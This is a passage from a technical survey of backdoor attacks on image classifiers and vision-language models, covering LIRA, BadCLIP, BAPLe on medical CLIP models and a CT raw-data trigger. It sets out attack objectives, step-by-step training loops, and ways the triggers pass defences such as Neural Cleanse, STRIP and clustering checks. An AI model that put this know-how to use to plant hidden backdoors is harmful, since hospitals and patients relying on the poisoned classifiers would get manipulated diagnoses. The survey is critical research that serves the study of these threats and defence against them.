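Doan and colleagues compared LIRA with Nguyen and Tran's warping attack, WaNet, on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10, German road signs (GTSRB) and Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs. They tested two kinds of backdoor. In the first, the model assigns every triggered image to the same target class. In the second, it assigns each one to the class after its true class, so a triggered "3" is classified as a "4".

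| Image set | Clean accuracy, LIRA | Success with one target, LIRA | Success with one target, WaNet | Success with shifted classes, LIRA | Success with shifted classes, WaNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 99% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94% | 100% | 99% | 94% | 93% |
| GTSRB | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 58% | 100% | 99% | 59% | 58% |

The clean accuracies are for the backdoor with one target, and are similar to those of classifiers without a backdoor. The 59% on Tiny ImageNet partly reflects the classifier's low accuracy. To move an image to the next class, the classifier first has to recognise the true one, which it does only 58% of the time even on clean images.

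For a single target, LIRA leads WaNet by only one or two percentage points, so its main advantage is how small its noise is. The noise budget in these experiments was 0.005, which is about 1.3 grey levels out of 255 if black is 0 and white is 1, as is usual. This is much less than the common budget of 8 levels. In a human inspection test, people did no better than guessing.

Doan and colleagues saw no significant difference in performance between noise budgets from 0.001 to 0.1. The smallest budget is about a quarter of a grey level, and ordinary image files store only whole levels, so saving the picture would normally erase noise that small. The attack may still work on unrounded pixel values in memory, but an attacker who must deliver an image file needs to change some pixels by at least one level.

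Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, designed their trigger around this rounding problem. Their generator gives each pixel value a probability of rising one level, falling one level or staying the same, and the attacker draws the noise from these probabilities. Random draws have no useful gradient, so they trained a small network to imitate the drawing step and passed gradients through it. On road signs, the trigger changed about 0.7% of the pixel values and succeeded 99.9% of the time, while clean accuracy fell from 98.1% to 97.6%. This suggests that whole-number noise can be as faint as LIRA's and still work, at least when the attacker trains the entire classifier.

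LIRA also passed three defences that were standard at the time. Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored models scores below its threshold of 2 on all four image sets. A score above 2 suggests a backdoor, though the LIRA and BadCLIP papers both state this rule backwards. The low scores are weak evidence of stealth, since Neural Cleanse looks for small patches and LIRA's trigger is not a small patch. Grad-CAM's heat maps were almost identical for clean and triggered images.

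The third defence, STRIP, blends an incoming image with several others. A fixed trigger often survives the blending, so a prediction that stays the same across the blends suggests a backdoor. LIRA's noise depends on the exact image and is probably disrupted by blending, so predictions on the blended images varied about as much as a clean model's.

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) later reported less favourable results for LIRA. Without a defence, LIRA succeeded on 91% to 98% of triggered CIFAR images. Two defences cut this to 15% or less, while another left it above 80%. LIRA's resistance to removal therefore depends heavily on the defence, and passing the three tests of 2021 is weak evidence that it would withstand others.

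### BadCLIP: a trigger that also changes the prompt

LIRA can adjust every parameter of the classifier, and Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, accordingly list it among the attacks that require control of training. Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *BadCLIP*, showed how to plant a backdoor through prompt learning alone, with both of CLIP's encoders frozen. (Another attack called BadCLIP, from about the same time, poisons training data instead.)

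The attacker in BadCLIP knows the pretrained model completely and has 16 labelled images per class. The trigger is a single noise pattern $\delta$ that the attacker adds to every image. It changes the image vector, as any trigger for a frozen encoder must, but also the text vectors.

Instead of one fixed prompt, BadCLIP learns a small two-layer network $h_\phi$ that writes a prompt for each image. The network takes the image vector and returns four prompt vectors, which go in front of each class name $c_i$. CLIP's probability for class $i$ is then

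$$P(i\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f_I(x),\,f_T(h_\phi(x),c_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f_I(x),\,f_T(h_\phi(x),c_j))/\tau\big)}$$

The constant $\tau$, which comes from CLIP's original training, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Suppose the target class is "cat" and someone adds the noise to a picture of a dog. The image vector shifts, so $h_\phi$ produces different prompt vectors, which shift the text vector for "cat" too. The attacker can train $h_\phi$ so that the image vector and the "cat" text vector end up close together.

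The attacker minimises the sum of a trigger loss and a clean loss:

$$\min_{\phi,\,\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(t\mid x+\delta)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(y\mid x)\big]\qquad\text{with}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the target class and $y$ the true one. The noise appears only in the first term, but $\phi$ appears in both, so the prompt network, like LIRA's classifier, has to serve both the attack and accuracy on clean images.

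Bai and colleagues found that training $\phi$ and $\delta$ together from the start gave worse solutions, so they added a *warm-up*. They initialized $h_\phi$ randomly, froze it and trained only the noise $\delta$ for three epochs, then trained both for another ten.

### Success rates and the cost to clean accuracy

Bai and colleagues tested BadCLIP on 11 image sets, including everyday objects, pets, cars, food, textures and satellite pictures. They trained the prompt on half of the classes in each set, the "seen" classes, and tested it on both halves. For the unseen classes, the model was given only the class names. The table shows averages over the 11 sets. CoOp and CoCoOp are prompt-learning methods without a backdoor. CoOp learns a fixed prompt, while CoCoOp adapts the prompt to each image. BadCLIP builds on CoCoOp.

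| Method | Clean accuracy, seen | Clean accuracy, unseen | Attack success, seen | Attack success, unseen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP with a handwritten prompt | 69.3% | 74.2% | – | – |
| CoOp | 82.7% | 63.2% | – | – |
| CoCoOp | 80.5% | 71.7% | – | – |
| BadCLIP | 79.6% | 69.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| BadCLIP without warm-up | 78.1% | 67.8% | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| Backdoor with a fixed prompt | 76.2% | 62.7% | 95.3% | 2.2% |

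CoCoOp is the fairest comparison for clean accuracy because it has the same kind of prompt network as BadCLIP. Compared with CoCoOp, the backdoor lowers accuracy by 0.9 percentage points on seen classes and 1.8 on unseen ones. A customer would struggle to notice losses this small, especially since BadCLIP is still about ten points more accurate than the handwritten prompt on seen classes.

On some datasets, though, BadCLIP lost much more clean accuracy than the averages suggest. On unseen breeds in the pet set, clean accuracy was 84.0% with BadCLIP and 97.7% with CoCoOp. On unseen classes of satellite pictures, it was 53.4% with BadCLIP and 60.0% with CoCoOp. BadCLIP was sometimes more accurate, for example by eight points on unseen aircraft. A customer who tested the prompt on new pet breeds would still have good reason to reject it, even without suspecting a backdoor.

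The last row of the table shows that the attack needs the image-dependent prompt mainly for unseen classes. With a fixed prompt, it still succeeded on 95% of images from seen classes, but almost never on unseen ones. So if the classes are the same in training and use, learned noise and a fixed prompt are mostly enough. The fixed prompt's clean accuracy on seen classes was 6.5 points below CoOp's, perhaps because the same fixed decision boundaries had to suit both clean and triggered images. Different training settings could also explain some of the gap.

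BadCLIP also transferred between image sets. After training on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the same noise and prompt network succeeded on an average of 99.98% of images from the ten other sets. Bai and colleagues appear to have kept the original target class among the possible answers in these tests. If so, they showed that the trigger can send unfamiliar images to that class, but not that it works when that class is unavailable.

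BadCLIP needs little data. With one labelled image per class, its success rate was between 88% and 98% on the three datasets that Bai and colleagues tested, and with four per class it was above 98%. They also compared BadCLIP with BadEncoder, an attack that retrains CLIP's whole image encoder. BadEncoder's success rate was 99.96% with 50,000 additional images but only 17% with 1,000. BadCLIP reached 98.6% on the same task with no additional images.

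### What the warm-up and the noise budget contribute

The warm-up mainly improved clean accuracy, by 1.5 percentage points on seen classes and 2.1 on unseen ones. The attack success rate was already above 98% without it. Bai and colleagues suggest that the warm-up gives joint training a good starting point. If the noise already works, the prompt network probably has to contribute less to the attack and can fit the clean images better.

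However, the experiment doesn't isolate the order of training. The warm-up also gives the noise three extra epochs at a learning rate 50 times higher than in the joint stage, and Bai and colleagues do not mention compensating for this in the version without a warm-up. Some of the gain may come from training the noise more.

They also varied the budget from 0.1 to 4. Both the success rate and clean accuracy rose until the budget reached 1, then barely changed. The rise in clean accuracy fits the explanation above, because stronger noise, too, should leave the prompt network with less to do. The default budget of 4 is therefore more than the attack needed on these photographs.

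Bai and colleagues do not give a unit for the budget, but it appears to be grey levels out of 255, judging by their image-quality scores. The average PSNR was 40.5 decibels and the average SSIM was 0.964. That PSNR corresponds to a typical change of about 2.4 levels per pixel, which is plausible for noise capped at 4. On this scale, the two smallest budgets, 0.1 and 0.5, have the same rounding problem as LIRA's faintest noise.

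Later researchers used BadCLIP as a test case. *SABRE-FL* (2025) extends it to federated learning, in which several participants train a shared prompt without pooling their images. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tests a detector for prompt-tuned models against an adaptive version of BadCLIP.

The attacks differ in what they train at each point and in whether all images share the same noise:

| Attack and phase | What gradient descent adjusts | What stays frozen | Noise |
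|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, fitting the noise | The noise | The whole network | One shared pattern |
| Li and colleagues, retraining | The network | The noise | One shared pattern |
| LIRA, first stage | The generator and the classifier, with delayed changes to the poisoned images | Nothing | A pattern for each image |
| LIRA, second stage | The classifier | The generator | A pattern for each image |
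| Zhong and colleagues | The generator and the classifier | The small network that imitates random drawing | A pattern for each image, at most one grey level per pixel |
| Sun and colleagues, preparing the poison | The generator and a stand-in encoder, in turn | Nothing; the victim's encoder is out of reach | A pattern for each image |
| BadCLIP, warm-up | The noise | Both CLIP encoders and the randomly initialised prompt network | One shared pattern |
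| BadCLIP, joint training | The noise and the prompt network | Both CLIP encoders | One shared pattern |

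## BAPLe: noise and prompt learned together on medical models

Bai and colleagues tested BadCLIP mainly on everyday photographs. In 2024, Hanif and colleagues applied a similar idea to medical images in BAPLe, published at the medical imaging conference MICCAI. Like BadCLIP, BAPLe trains faint noise and a prompt together while both encoders stay frozen. But its trigger also includes a small, visible logo or piece of text in the corner of the image.

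### The attacker as a service provider

The attacker in BAPLe runs the prompt-tuning service described earlier. Hospitals have good reason to want a custom prompt, because it can make a model much more accurate. PLIP is a vision-language model for histopathology images, which show stained tissue under a microscope. With a handwritten prompt, it correctly classified 57.8% of images in a colorectal tissue collection, according to *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025). Hanif and colleagues got 90.8% from the same model on the same collection with an ordinary learned prompt.

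BAPLe assumes an attacker who has full access to the public model but only a few labelled images and too little computing power to retrain the encoders. The paper also describes the attacker as able to poison part of the training data, but this understates what the method needs. The attacker has to run the training, because the noise changes after every batch.

One conference reviewer of the paper by Hanif and colleagues found the clinical scenario poorly justified, and a meta-reviewer recommended rejection, saying that such attacks are not a common concern in medical imaging. The researchers replied with another scenario, in which someone releases an infected version of an open medical model.

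BAPLe trains its prompt on a few hundred images with a single graphics card, and training a prompt without a backdoor takes no more than that. A hospital with the labelled images and one competent engineer could therefore train its own prompt. The service scenario is more plausible for hospitals without such an engineer.

### The objective and the training loop

BAPLe minimises the general backdoor objective over the prompt $p$ and the noise $\delta$:

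$$\min_{p,\,\delta}\;\lambda_c\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}L\big(f(x;p),\,y\big)+\lambda_p\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}L\big(f(B(x);p),\,\eta(y)\big)$$

$$\text{with}\quad B(x)=(x+\delta)\oplus q\quad\text{and}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Here $q$ is the visible patch, and $\oplus$ means placing it on the image after adding the noise. The patch stays fixed during training. The budget applies only to $\delta$, so it doesn't limit how much the patch changes the pixels it covers.

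The function $f(x;p)$ returns the image's cosine similarity to each class, and all the classes share the same learned prompt. Hanif and colleagues used a prompt of 16 vectors, which contain several thousand adjustable numbers in total. The noise has far more, with one for each pixel in each colour channel, or 150,528 for a 224-by-224 colour image.

The colorectal tissue collection, known as Kather, shows how the loop works. It has nine classes, which *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) lists as fat, background, debris, lymphocytes, mucus, smooth muscle, normal colon lining, cancer-associated connective tissue and cancer. Suppose the attacker wants every triggered image classified as normal colon lining. The algorithm that Hanif and colleagues published then repeats these steps:

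1. Draw a batch of clean images and images to poison. Add the current noise and the patch to the latter, and change their labels to "normal colon lining".
2. Run the nine prompts through the text encoder and all the images through the image encoder.
3. Compute the similarity of every image vector to each of the nine text vectors.
4. Compute the cross-entropy loss on the clean and poisoned images, and add the two parts.
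5. Move the prompt a small step against its gradient, $p\leftarrow p-\alpha\nabla_pL$.
6. Move the noise a small step against its own gradient, $\delta\leftarrow\delta-\beta\nabla_\delta L$.
7. Clip every value in the noise to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $+\epsilon$.

The step sizes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can differ. With 288 training images, batches of 16 and 50 epochs, the loop runs about 900 times. The service then gives the prompt to the hospital and keeps the noise.

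BAPLe uses neither BadCLIP's warm-up nor LIRA's delay. Both of its encoders stay frozen, which may make joint training easier than it was for LIRA. However, BadCLIP's encoders were frozen too, and Bai and colleagues still got better clean accuracy with a warm-up.

### How the gradient reaches the pixels

Training never updates a frozen encoder's parameters, but the encoder is still a chain of differentiable operations, so the attacker can calculate how a small change to any pixel would affect the loss.

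Consider one poisoned image with image vector $v=f_I(B(x))$. Let $\hat v$ be the same vector scaled to length 1, $w_i$ the text vector of class $i$, also of length 1, and $s_i$ the cosine similarity between them. $P_i$ is the probability that the model gives class $i$, $t$ is the target class, and $\tau$ plays the same role as in BadCLIP's formula. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image vector is

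$$\nabla_vL=\frac{1}{\tau\|v\|}\sum_i\big(P_i-\mathbf 1[i=t]\big)\big(w_i-s_i\hat v\big)$$

The term $\mathbf 1[i=t]$ is 1 for the target class and 0 for the others. The target class therefore has a negative weight, and every other class has a positive weight equal to its probability. A small step against the gradient turns the image vector towards the target's text vector and away from those of the most probable other classes.

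The X-ray in the earlier example scored 0.31 against the pneumonia sentence and 0.27 against the normal one. If $\tau$ is 0.01, this gap gives pneumonia a probability of 98%, and the gradient is large. Once the noise has raised the probability of "normal" to 99%, both weights are only 0.01 in size, so this X-ray has little further influence on the noise.

The next step carries the gradient from the image vector back to the pixels:

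$$\nabla_\delta L=J^{\top}\nabla_vL,\qquad J_{kj}=\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial x_j}$$

The matrix $J$ contains the effect of each pixel on each number in the image vector. It would have tens of millions of entries, but the attacker never has to compute it in full. *Backpropagation*, the standard way to compute gradients in neural networks, starts at the encoder's last layer and works back to the first, multiplying by one layer's derivatives at a time. It produces one number per pixel and colour channel, which the attacker uses to decide whether to brighten or darken that value.

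All the poisoned images share the same noise, so their gradients add up. A change that helps one image but hurts the others tends to cancel out. If the patch completely replaces the pixels under it, the gradient there is zero and the noise under the patch never changes.

The prompt's gradient passes back through the text encoder and comes from both clean and poisoned images. The noise gets a gradient only from poisoned images, because clean images don't contain it.

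Hanif and colleagues report that BAPLe reduces GPU usage by 33% to 35% compared with retraining the whole model. The reduction is modest for a method that adjusts so few parameters, probably because the attacker still has to run a forward and backward pass through the entire image encoder for every poisoned image.

Unlike BadCLIP, BAPLe uses the same prompt for every image, so the trigger doesn't change the text vectors. The noise is also the same for every test image. The attack therefore depends on a single noise pattern that can push the vectors of very different images across fixed class boundaries.

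### Four models and six collections of images

Hanif and colleagues attacked four public models. MedCLIP was trained on chest X-rays, BioMedCLIP on many kinds of medical images with captions, and PLIP and QuiltNet on histopathology images. They tested MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP on three X-ray datasets (COVID-X, RSNA18 and MIMIC-CXR) and PLIP and QuiltNet on three histopathology datasets (Kather, PanNuke and DigestPath), for a total of twelve model-dataset pairs.

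For each pair they trained on 32 randomly chosen images per class, with a noise budget of 8/255 and a stated poison rate of 5%. The 24-by-24-pixel patch sat in the bottom left corner. They used each class in turn as the target and averaged the results.

The BAPLe paper compares its method with three older triggers: a BadNets patch, WaNet's warping and FIBA's frequency blending. It tests each of these in two ways, with a learned prompt and frozen encoders, and with the whole model retrained. The table shows seven of the twelve pairs, all with frozen encoders.

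| Model and images | Clean accuracy, no backdoor | Clean accuracy, BAPLe | Attack success, BAPLe | Attack success, BadNets patch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MedCLIP, COVID-X | 82.2% | 80.5% | 99.4% | 51.0% |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC | 58.5% | 47.2% | 99.1% | 28.4% |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID-X | 84.3% | 84.1% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| BioMedCLIP, MIMIC | 35.1% | 36.8% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| PLIP, Kather | 90.8% | 91.6% | 98.7% | 60.1% |
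| QuiltNet, Kather | 89.9% | 90.8% | 90.4% | 15.1% |
| QuiltNet, PanNuke | 82.9% | 82.4% | 91.8% | 75.7% |

BAPLe's attack success rate was above 90% for all twelve pairs. In eleven of them, the backdoor lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points, and in several the backdoored prompt was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one.

The exception is MedCLIP on MIMIC, where clean accuracy fell from 58.5% to 47.2%. The older triggers lowered it by at most 2.6 points on the same model and dataset, so poisoning a prompt doesn't always do this much damage. Hanif and colleagues don't discuss the drop. A hospital that had trained its own prompt for comparison would notice it immediately, but one that relied on the service might conclude that the task was hard.

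BAPLe had a higher attack success rate than all the older attacks on almost every pairing of model and collection. The paper claims this for every pairing, but the BadNets patch narrowly beat BAPLe on BioMedCLIP with MIMIC. With BioMedCLIP, the patch succeeded at least 94% of the time on all three X-ray collections, so learned noise could add little. The noise made the biggest difference with MedCLIP, where none of the older triggers succeeded more than 52% of the time.

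Without a backdoor, BioMedCLIP classified only 35.1% of the MIMIC X-rays correctly. No hospital should use a classifier that inaccurate, so a nearly perfect attack on it is mostly of technical interest. The tissue results are more worrying because those classifiers are accurate enough to be useful.

Retraining the whole model helped some of the older triggers. The BadNets patch rose from 60.1% to 89.3% with PLIP on Kather, as one would expect if the encoder can learn to detect it, but only reached 57.4% with MedCLIP on COVID-X. Hanif and colleagues suggest that a large network overfits when it has so few training images. The comparison is therefore fair for an attacker with little data, but it doesn't show that BAPLe would beat the older attacks if both had thousands of images.

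### How much the noise contributes

Hanif and colleagues varied one setting at a time for PLIP on Kather. Two of these experiments separate the noise from the patch:

| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patch only | 89.5% | 82.8% |
| Noise only, budget 8/255 | 92.2% | 93.7% |
| Patch and noise, budget 2/255 | 91.0% | 82.7% |
| Patch and noise, budget 4/255 | 89.8% | 86.7% |
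| Patch and noise, budget 8/255 | 91.3% | 99.9% |
| Patch and noise, budget 32/255 | 85.1% | 100.0% |
| Patch and noise, budget 128/255 | 36.7% | 100.0% |

Noise alone succeeded on 93.7% of the images, so a learned pattern within the common budget can usually trigger the backdoor without a visible mark. But this result comes from one model, one collection and apparently one target class. All the results in the main table come from the full trigger, which includes a visible patch covering about 1% of a 224-by-224 image.

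With a noise budget of 2/255, the attack did no better than with the patch alone. The noise added about 4 points at 4/255 and 17 at 8/255. BadCLIP worked with much fainter noise on everyday photographs, where raising the budget above 1/255 barely helped. The two attacks differ in too many ways to say why. BadCLIP's adaptable prompt may make up for weaker noise, or its three epochs of warm-up may produce a better pattern.

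Hanif and colleagues describe the patch and the noise as working in synergy. The patch alone fails on 17.2% of images and the noise alone on 6.3%, so if they failed independently, using both would leave about 1.1% unaffected. The actual figure was 0.1%, but the corresponding 99.9% success rate probably overstates how well the attack works in general. It comes from the first of Kather's nine classes, which had the highest success rate. Of the other eight, seven ranged from 96.9% to 99.3% and one reached 99.8%, and the average was 98.7%. The patch was also in the bottom left corner, the best of nine positions. The other eight positions gave 97.0% to 98.7%, so there the patch would add only three to five percentage points to the success rate of noise alone.

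Clean accuracy varied between 89.9% and 92.6% depending on the target class, which shows roughly how much it can vary for unimportant reasons. Most of the differences in clean accuracy between trigger designs are within that range, but the losses at large budgets exceed it.

Strong noise probably lowers accuracy on clean images because it moves the vectors of noisy images far from those of any normal tissue. The target's text vector then has to lie close to these unusual vectors and fits real images of its own class less well. Large patches also lowered clean accuracy, which fell from 91.3% with a patch of 24 by 24 pixels to 70.1% with one of 32 by 32. That drop is suspiciously steep for eight more pixels per side, and an unlucky run could explain some of it.

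None of these experiments used an untampered prompt, so they don't show how much of the effect depends on the backdoored one. A reviewer of the paper by Hanif and colleagues also noted that no experiment isolates the learned prompt.

The reviewers also asked what the patch was, and Hanif and colleagues replied that it was a natural-looking logo or piece of text of a kind common in medical images. Like the "L" marker in BadToken, it might cause false activation, since a hospital's own images could set off part of the backdoor if they carry a similar mark. Testing this would require training the prompt on the full trigger and then testing it with the patch alone. The patch-only figure in the table probably comes from a prompt trained on the patch alone, so it doesn't answer this question.

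A logo in the corner should also look more natural on X-rays than on tissue images, because X-rays often have lettering near the edge. The images in Kather are small crops from much larger slides, so a logo would look out of place.

### How many poisoned images it takes

Hanif and colleagues equate their 5% poison rate with 8 poisoned images out of 288. But 8 images is only 2.8%, and 5% would be about 14. Eight images would match their run at a 3% poison rate, which had a success rate of 95.2%. Either the rate or the count must be wrong, or the percentage refers to something other than the 288 images. In any case, the attacker needs to poison very few images.

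They also varied the poison rate and the number of training images per class. Multiplying the stated rate by the number of images gives a nominal count of poisoned images for each run, and the success rate follows this count fairly closely:

| Images per class | Poison rate | Poisoned images (calculated) | Attack success rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 5% | 0.9 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.8 | 53.5% |
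| 32 | 1% | 2.9 | 58.6% |
| 8 | 5% | 3.6 | 61.3% |
| 12 | 5% | 5.4 | 93.8% |
| 32 | 2% | 5.8 | 71.9% |
| 16 | 5% | 7.2 | 88.7% |
| 32 | 3% | 8.6 | 95.2% |
| 32 | 4% | 11.5 | 97.7% |
| 32 | 5% | 14.4 | 99.9% |

The attack succeeded around 60% of the time both with 1% of 288 images poisoned and with 5% of 72, which is about three poisoned images in each case. So its success seems to depend more on the number of poisoned images than on their share of the training set. This makes sense for learned noise, because a pattern fitted to three images may rely on details that other images don't have. An attacker who runs the training can choose the number freely, and the hospital never sees the poisoned copies. The main drawback of adding more is lower clean accuracy, which fell to 84.7% at a poison rate of 30%.

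The attack may have succeeded only 0.8% of the time with two images per class because no images were poisoned. Five per cent of 18 images is less than one, so the software would have poisoned none if it rounded down. The run's clean accuracy of 89.9% supports this, since it was higher than in the runs with 4, 8, 12 and 16 images per class and close to the 90.8% of an ordinary prompt trained on 32. If no images were poisoned, the run did not test whether a backdoor is possible with two images per class.

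### What a useless trigger would score

The success rates of the older triggers are harder to interpret than they look because Hanif and colleagues don't mention excluding images that already belong to the target class. If these images count, a useless trigger can seem to work, as in the earlier two-class example, and averaging its success rate over all the target classes gives a fixed score.

The reason is that the model gives each image exactly one answer. With $C$ classes and $N$ test images, and $\hat y(x)$ as the model's answer for image $x$, a trigger without any effect scores

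$$\frac1C\sum_{t=1}^{C}\;\frac1N\sum_{x}\mathbf 1[\hat y(x)=t]=\frac1C$$

This holds regardless of the model's accuracy or how common each class is, as long as the model makes the same predictions with the prompts trained for different targets. The result is therefore 50% with two classes and 11% with nine.

Kather has nine classes. PanNuke usually has two, benign and malignant, as in *Disease-informed Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2024), and so does DigestPath, according to *AI-Driven Digital Pathology*. The number of classes in the X-ray collections varies because researchers divide them differently. *MedCLIP* (2022), which introduced the model, uses two classes each for its COVID and RSNA images and five for MIMIC, while *Disease-informed Adaptation* uses three for a version of COVID-X.

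*Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models*, which covers the same models and collections, gives indirect evidence about the versions used here. It reports that MedCLIP's average confidence was 50% on COVID and 34% on RSNA18. A model choosing between two classes always gives its answer a probability of at least 50%, so RSNA18 must have had at least three classes. The figures suggest that MedCLIP spreads its probabilities almost evenly, over two classes on COVID and three on RSNA18.

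With these class counts, several of the weak results look like no result at all:

| Model and images | Useless trigger, if target images count | BadNets patch | WaNet | FIBA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MedCLIP, COVID-X | 50%, if two classes | 51.0% | 47.0% | 51.1% |
| MedCLIP, RSNA18 | 33%, if three classes | 37.3% | 31.9% | 36.0% |
| QuiltNet, DigestPath | 50% | 51.8% | 49.2% | 54.7% |
| QuiltNet, Kather | 11% | 15.1% | 18.5% | 17.4% |
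| PLIP, Kather | 11% | 60.1% | 24.3% | 30.3% |
| PLIP, DigestPath | 50% | 62.3% | 40.5% | 55.3% |

On the first three pairs, all the older triggers score within five points of what a useless trigger would. The 51% on COVID-X therefore probably doesn't mean that the BadNets patch fools MedCLIP half the time. On Kather, where a useless trigger scores much lower, 24% or 30% does show a small effect.

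Some numbers fit better if images from the target class don't count. A trigger with no effect would then score only through the model's ordinary mistakes, or about 1% for one class in Kather. The run with two images per class scored close to that, at 0.8%. If target images counted, it should have scored around 11%, unless the first class is rare or the patch pushed images into some other class. WaNet's 40.5% with PLIP on DigestPath is also lower than a trigger with no effect should score if target images count.

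The published figures therefore don't show which images Hanif and colleagues counted. Khan and colleagues say in BAPLe++ that they excluded images from the target class, but they copied the results for the older triggers from the 2024 paper, so their comparison doesn't show it either.

BAPLe's success rates remain high under both conventions, though some would need a correction. With two equally common classes, half of the test images already belong to the target class. If these all count as successes, QuiltNet's 91.8% on PanNuke means the trigger worked on 83.6% of the other half. For PLIP on Kather, the same correction only lowers 98.7% to 98.5%.

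### Why triggered images do not form one cluster

Some defences look for backdoors in the vectors that a network computes for its training images. In a typical backdoored classifier, triggered images from all classes have similar vectors, because the network has learned to respond to the trigger and largely ignore the rest of the image. A defender can check whether the vectors of images with the same label fall into two separate groups. If they do, one group may be real examples of the class and the other may be poisoned.

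Hanif and colleagues looked for such a group with t-SNE, a method that plots long vectors as points in two dimensions and is designed to keep close neighbours together. The triggered images formed several clusters rather than one, and these were arranged differently from the clean images' clusters.

Khan and colleagues found the same in their later experiments. They suggest that the prompt helps match triggered images to the target class, so the image vectors don't have to cluster.

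A two-dimensional example shows how this is possible. Suppose the text vectors are (1, 0) for the target class, (0, 1) for fat and (0, −1) for muscle. A fat image at (0, 2) has a dot product of 2 with "fat" and 0 with the target, so the model classifies it correctly. It also classifies a muscle image at (0, −2) correctly. If the noise adds (3, 0) to both, they move to (3, 2) and (3, −2). Each now has a dot product of 3 with the target and still 2 with its true class, so the model gives both the target label. The two images are as far apart as before, and a real image of the target class at (3, 0) would lie between them.

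This outcome is likely because BAPLe keeps the encoder frozen. The encoder was never trained to give the trigger special weight, so it still distinguishes fat from muscle when the noise is present. In LIRA and most earlier attacks, training could change the encoder so that it produced similar features for all triggered images.

A defence that looks only for one tight group of poisoned images may therefore miss BAPLe, although neither team tested such a defence against it. In the service scenario, the hospital receives a prompt but not the service's poisoned training images, so the defence would also have nothing to sort into groups. The hospital could only examine new images as they arrive.

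The t-SNE maps are weak evidence about how well that would work. Hanif and colleagues plotted clean and triggered images on separate maps and noted that their orientation differed. If they also ran t-SNE separately for each map, the difference means nothing, because t-SNE orients each map arbitrarily. Separate maps also can't show whether triggered images would stand out among clean ones. In the example, every triggered image moves by the same amount in the same direction, and a defender who knew where ordinary fat and muscle images lie could notice the shift.

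## A trigger added to raw CT data before the image exists

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System*, add the trigger to the readings a CT scanner records before there is an image, whereas BAPLe adds its noise to finished images. They call their attack the Learnable Trigger Generation Method (LTGM) and believe it is the first of its kind. After software turns the readings into an image, the trigger must leave no obvious marks in that image and still set off the backdoor in the classifier.

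### From X-ray readings to an image

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the patient from many angles and measures how much of each beam gets through. This gives the total absorption along the beam's path. A *sinogram* is the table of these totals, with one row per angle and one column per detector position. Its name comes from the sine curve that a single dense spot traces through the table as the scanner turns. For an image $x$ with coordinates $(u,v)$, the entry for angle $\varphi$ and position $r$ is

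$$s(\varphi,r)=\int_{u\cos\varphi+v\sin\varphi=r} x(u,v)\,d\ell$$

Computing a sinogram from an image in this way is called *forward projection*, written $s=Ax$. *Filtered back-projection* goes in the other direction. It smears each total back along the path of its beam and adds up the results from all angles:

$$R(s)(u,v)=\int_0^{\pi}(h*s_\varphi)(u\cos\varphi+v\sin\varphi)\,d\varphi$$

In a 3-by-3 image that is empty except for a dense pixel in the centre, the column totals and the row totals are both 0, 1, 0. Smearing both back gives the centre pixel a value of 2, its four direct neighbours 1 and the corners 0. With more angles the centre stands out better, but some blur remains. The method therefore first applies a filter $h$ to each sinogram row $s_\varphi$, which sharpens the result by lowering the values on either side of a peak.

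A real object affects the readings from every angle, but a mark drawn by hand in the sinogram usually doesn't. If someone changes the middle column total of an empty scan from 0 to 1 and leaves the row totals at 0, back-projection draws a line down the whole middle column. A white square in a sinogram becomes a band of streaks across the patient. An error in one detector at every angle becomes a ring, and *Improving Artifact Robustness for CT Deep Learning Models Without Labeled Artifact Images* (2025) simulates ring artefacts by randomly weakening each detector's readings. Similarly, electromagnetic spikes in raw MRI data cause a herringbone pattern in the image, as Saberi, Zhang and Akçakaya explain in *Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI* (2025).

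Yang and colleagues therefore consider it hard to design a trigger for raw data by hand. But there is a simple way around the problem, because forward projection and filtered back-projection are both linear. An attacker could draw a pattern $q$ on an image, compute its sinogram $Aq$ and add that to the patient's readings:

$$R(s+Aq)=R(s)+R(Aq)\approx R(s)+q$$

The pattern could be a small patch or noise that the attacker had learned on finished images, and the reconstructed scan would show it and very little else. Yang and colleagues did not test this. They put the older triggers, which were designed for images, directly into the sinogram.

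Linearity also means that any fixed trigger $T$ in the sinogram adds the same pattern $R(T)$ to every patient's image, unless the software clips or rescales the image afterwards. The classifier therefore receives LTGM's trigger as ordinary fixed noise. LTGM is new in where the attacker adds the trigger and how they calculate it.

### How LTGM calculates the trigger

LTGM starts by training the classifier on clean data, which Yang and colleagues call a warm-up. This step is necessary because a network with random parameters cannot show which readings matter for the diagnosis.

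The attacker then computes two gradient maps for each training scan $k$. The reconstruction map $G^k_{rec}$ describes how changes would affect the mean squared error between the reconstructed and true images. The diagnosis map $G^k_{task}$ describes how they would affect the classifier's loss. LTGM turns the reconstruction map into a heat map $H_k$ by setting every entry below the map's median to zero and normalising the rest:

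$$H_k(i,j)=\begin{cases}a/\mathrm{med}_k & \text{if } G^k_{rec}(i,j)\ge \mathrm{med}_k\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

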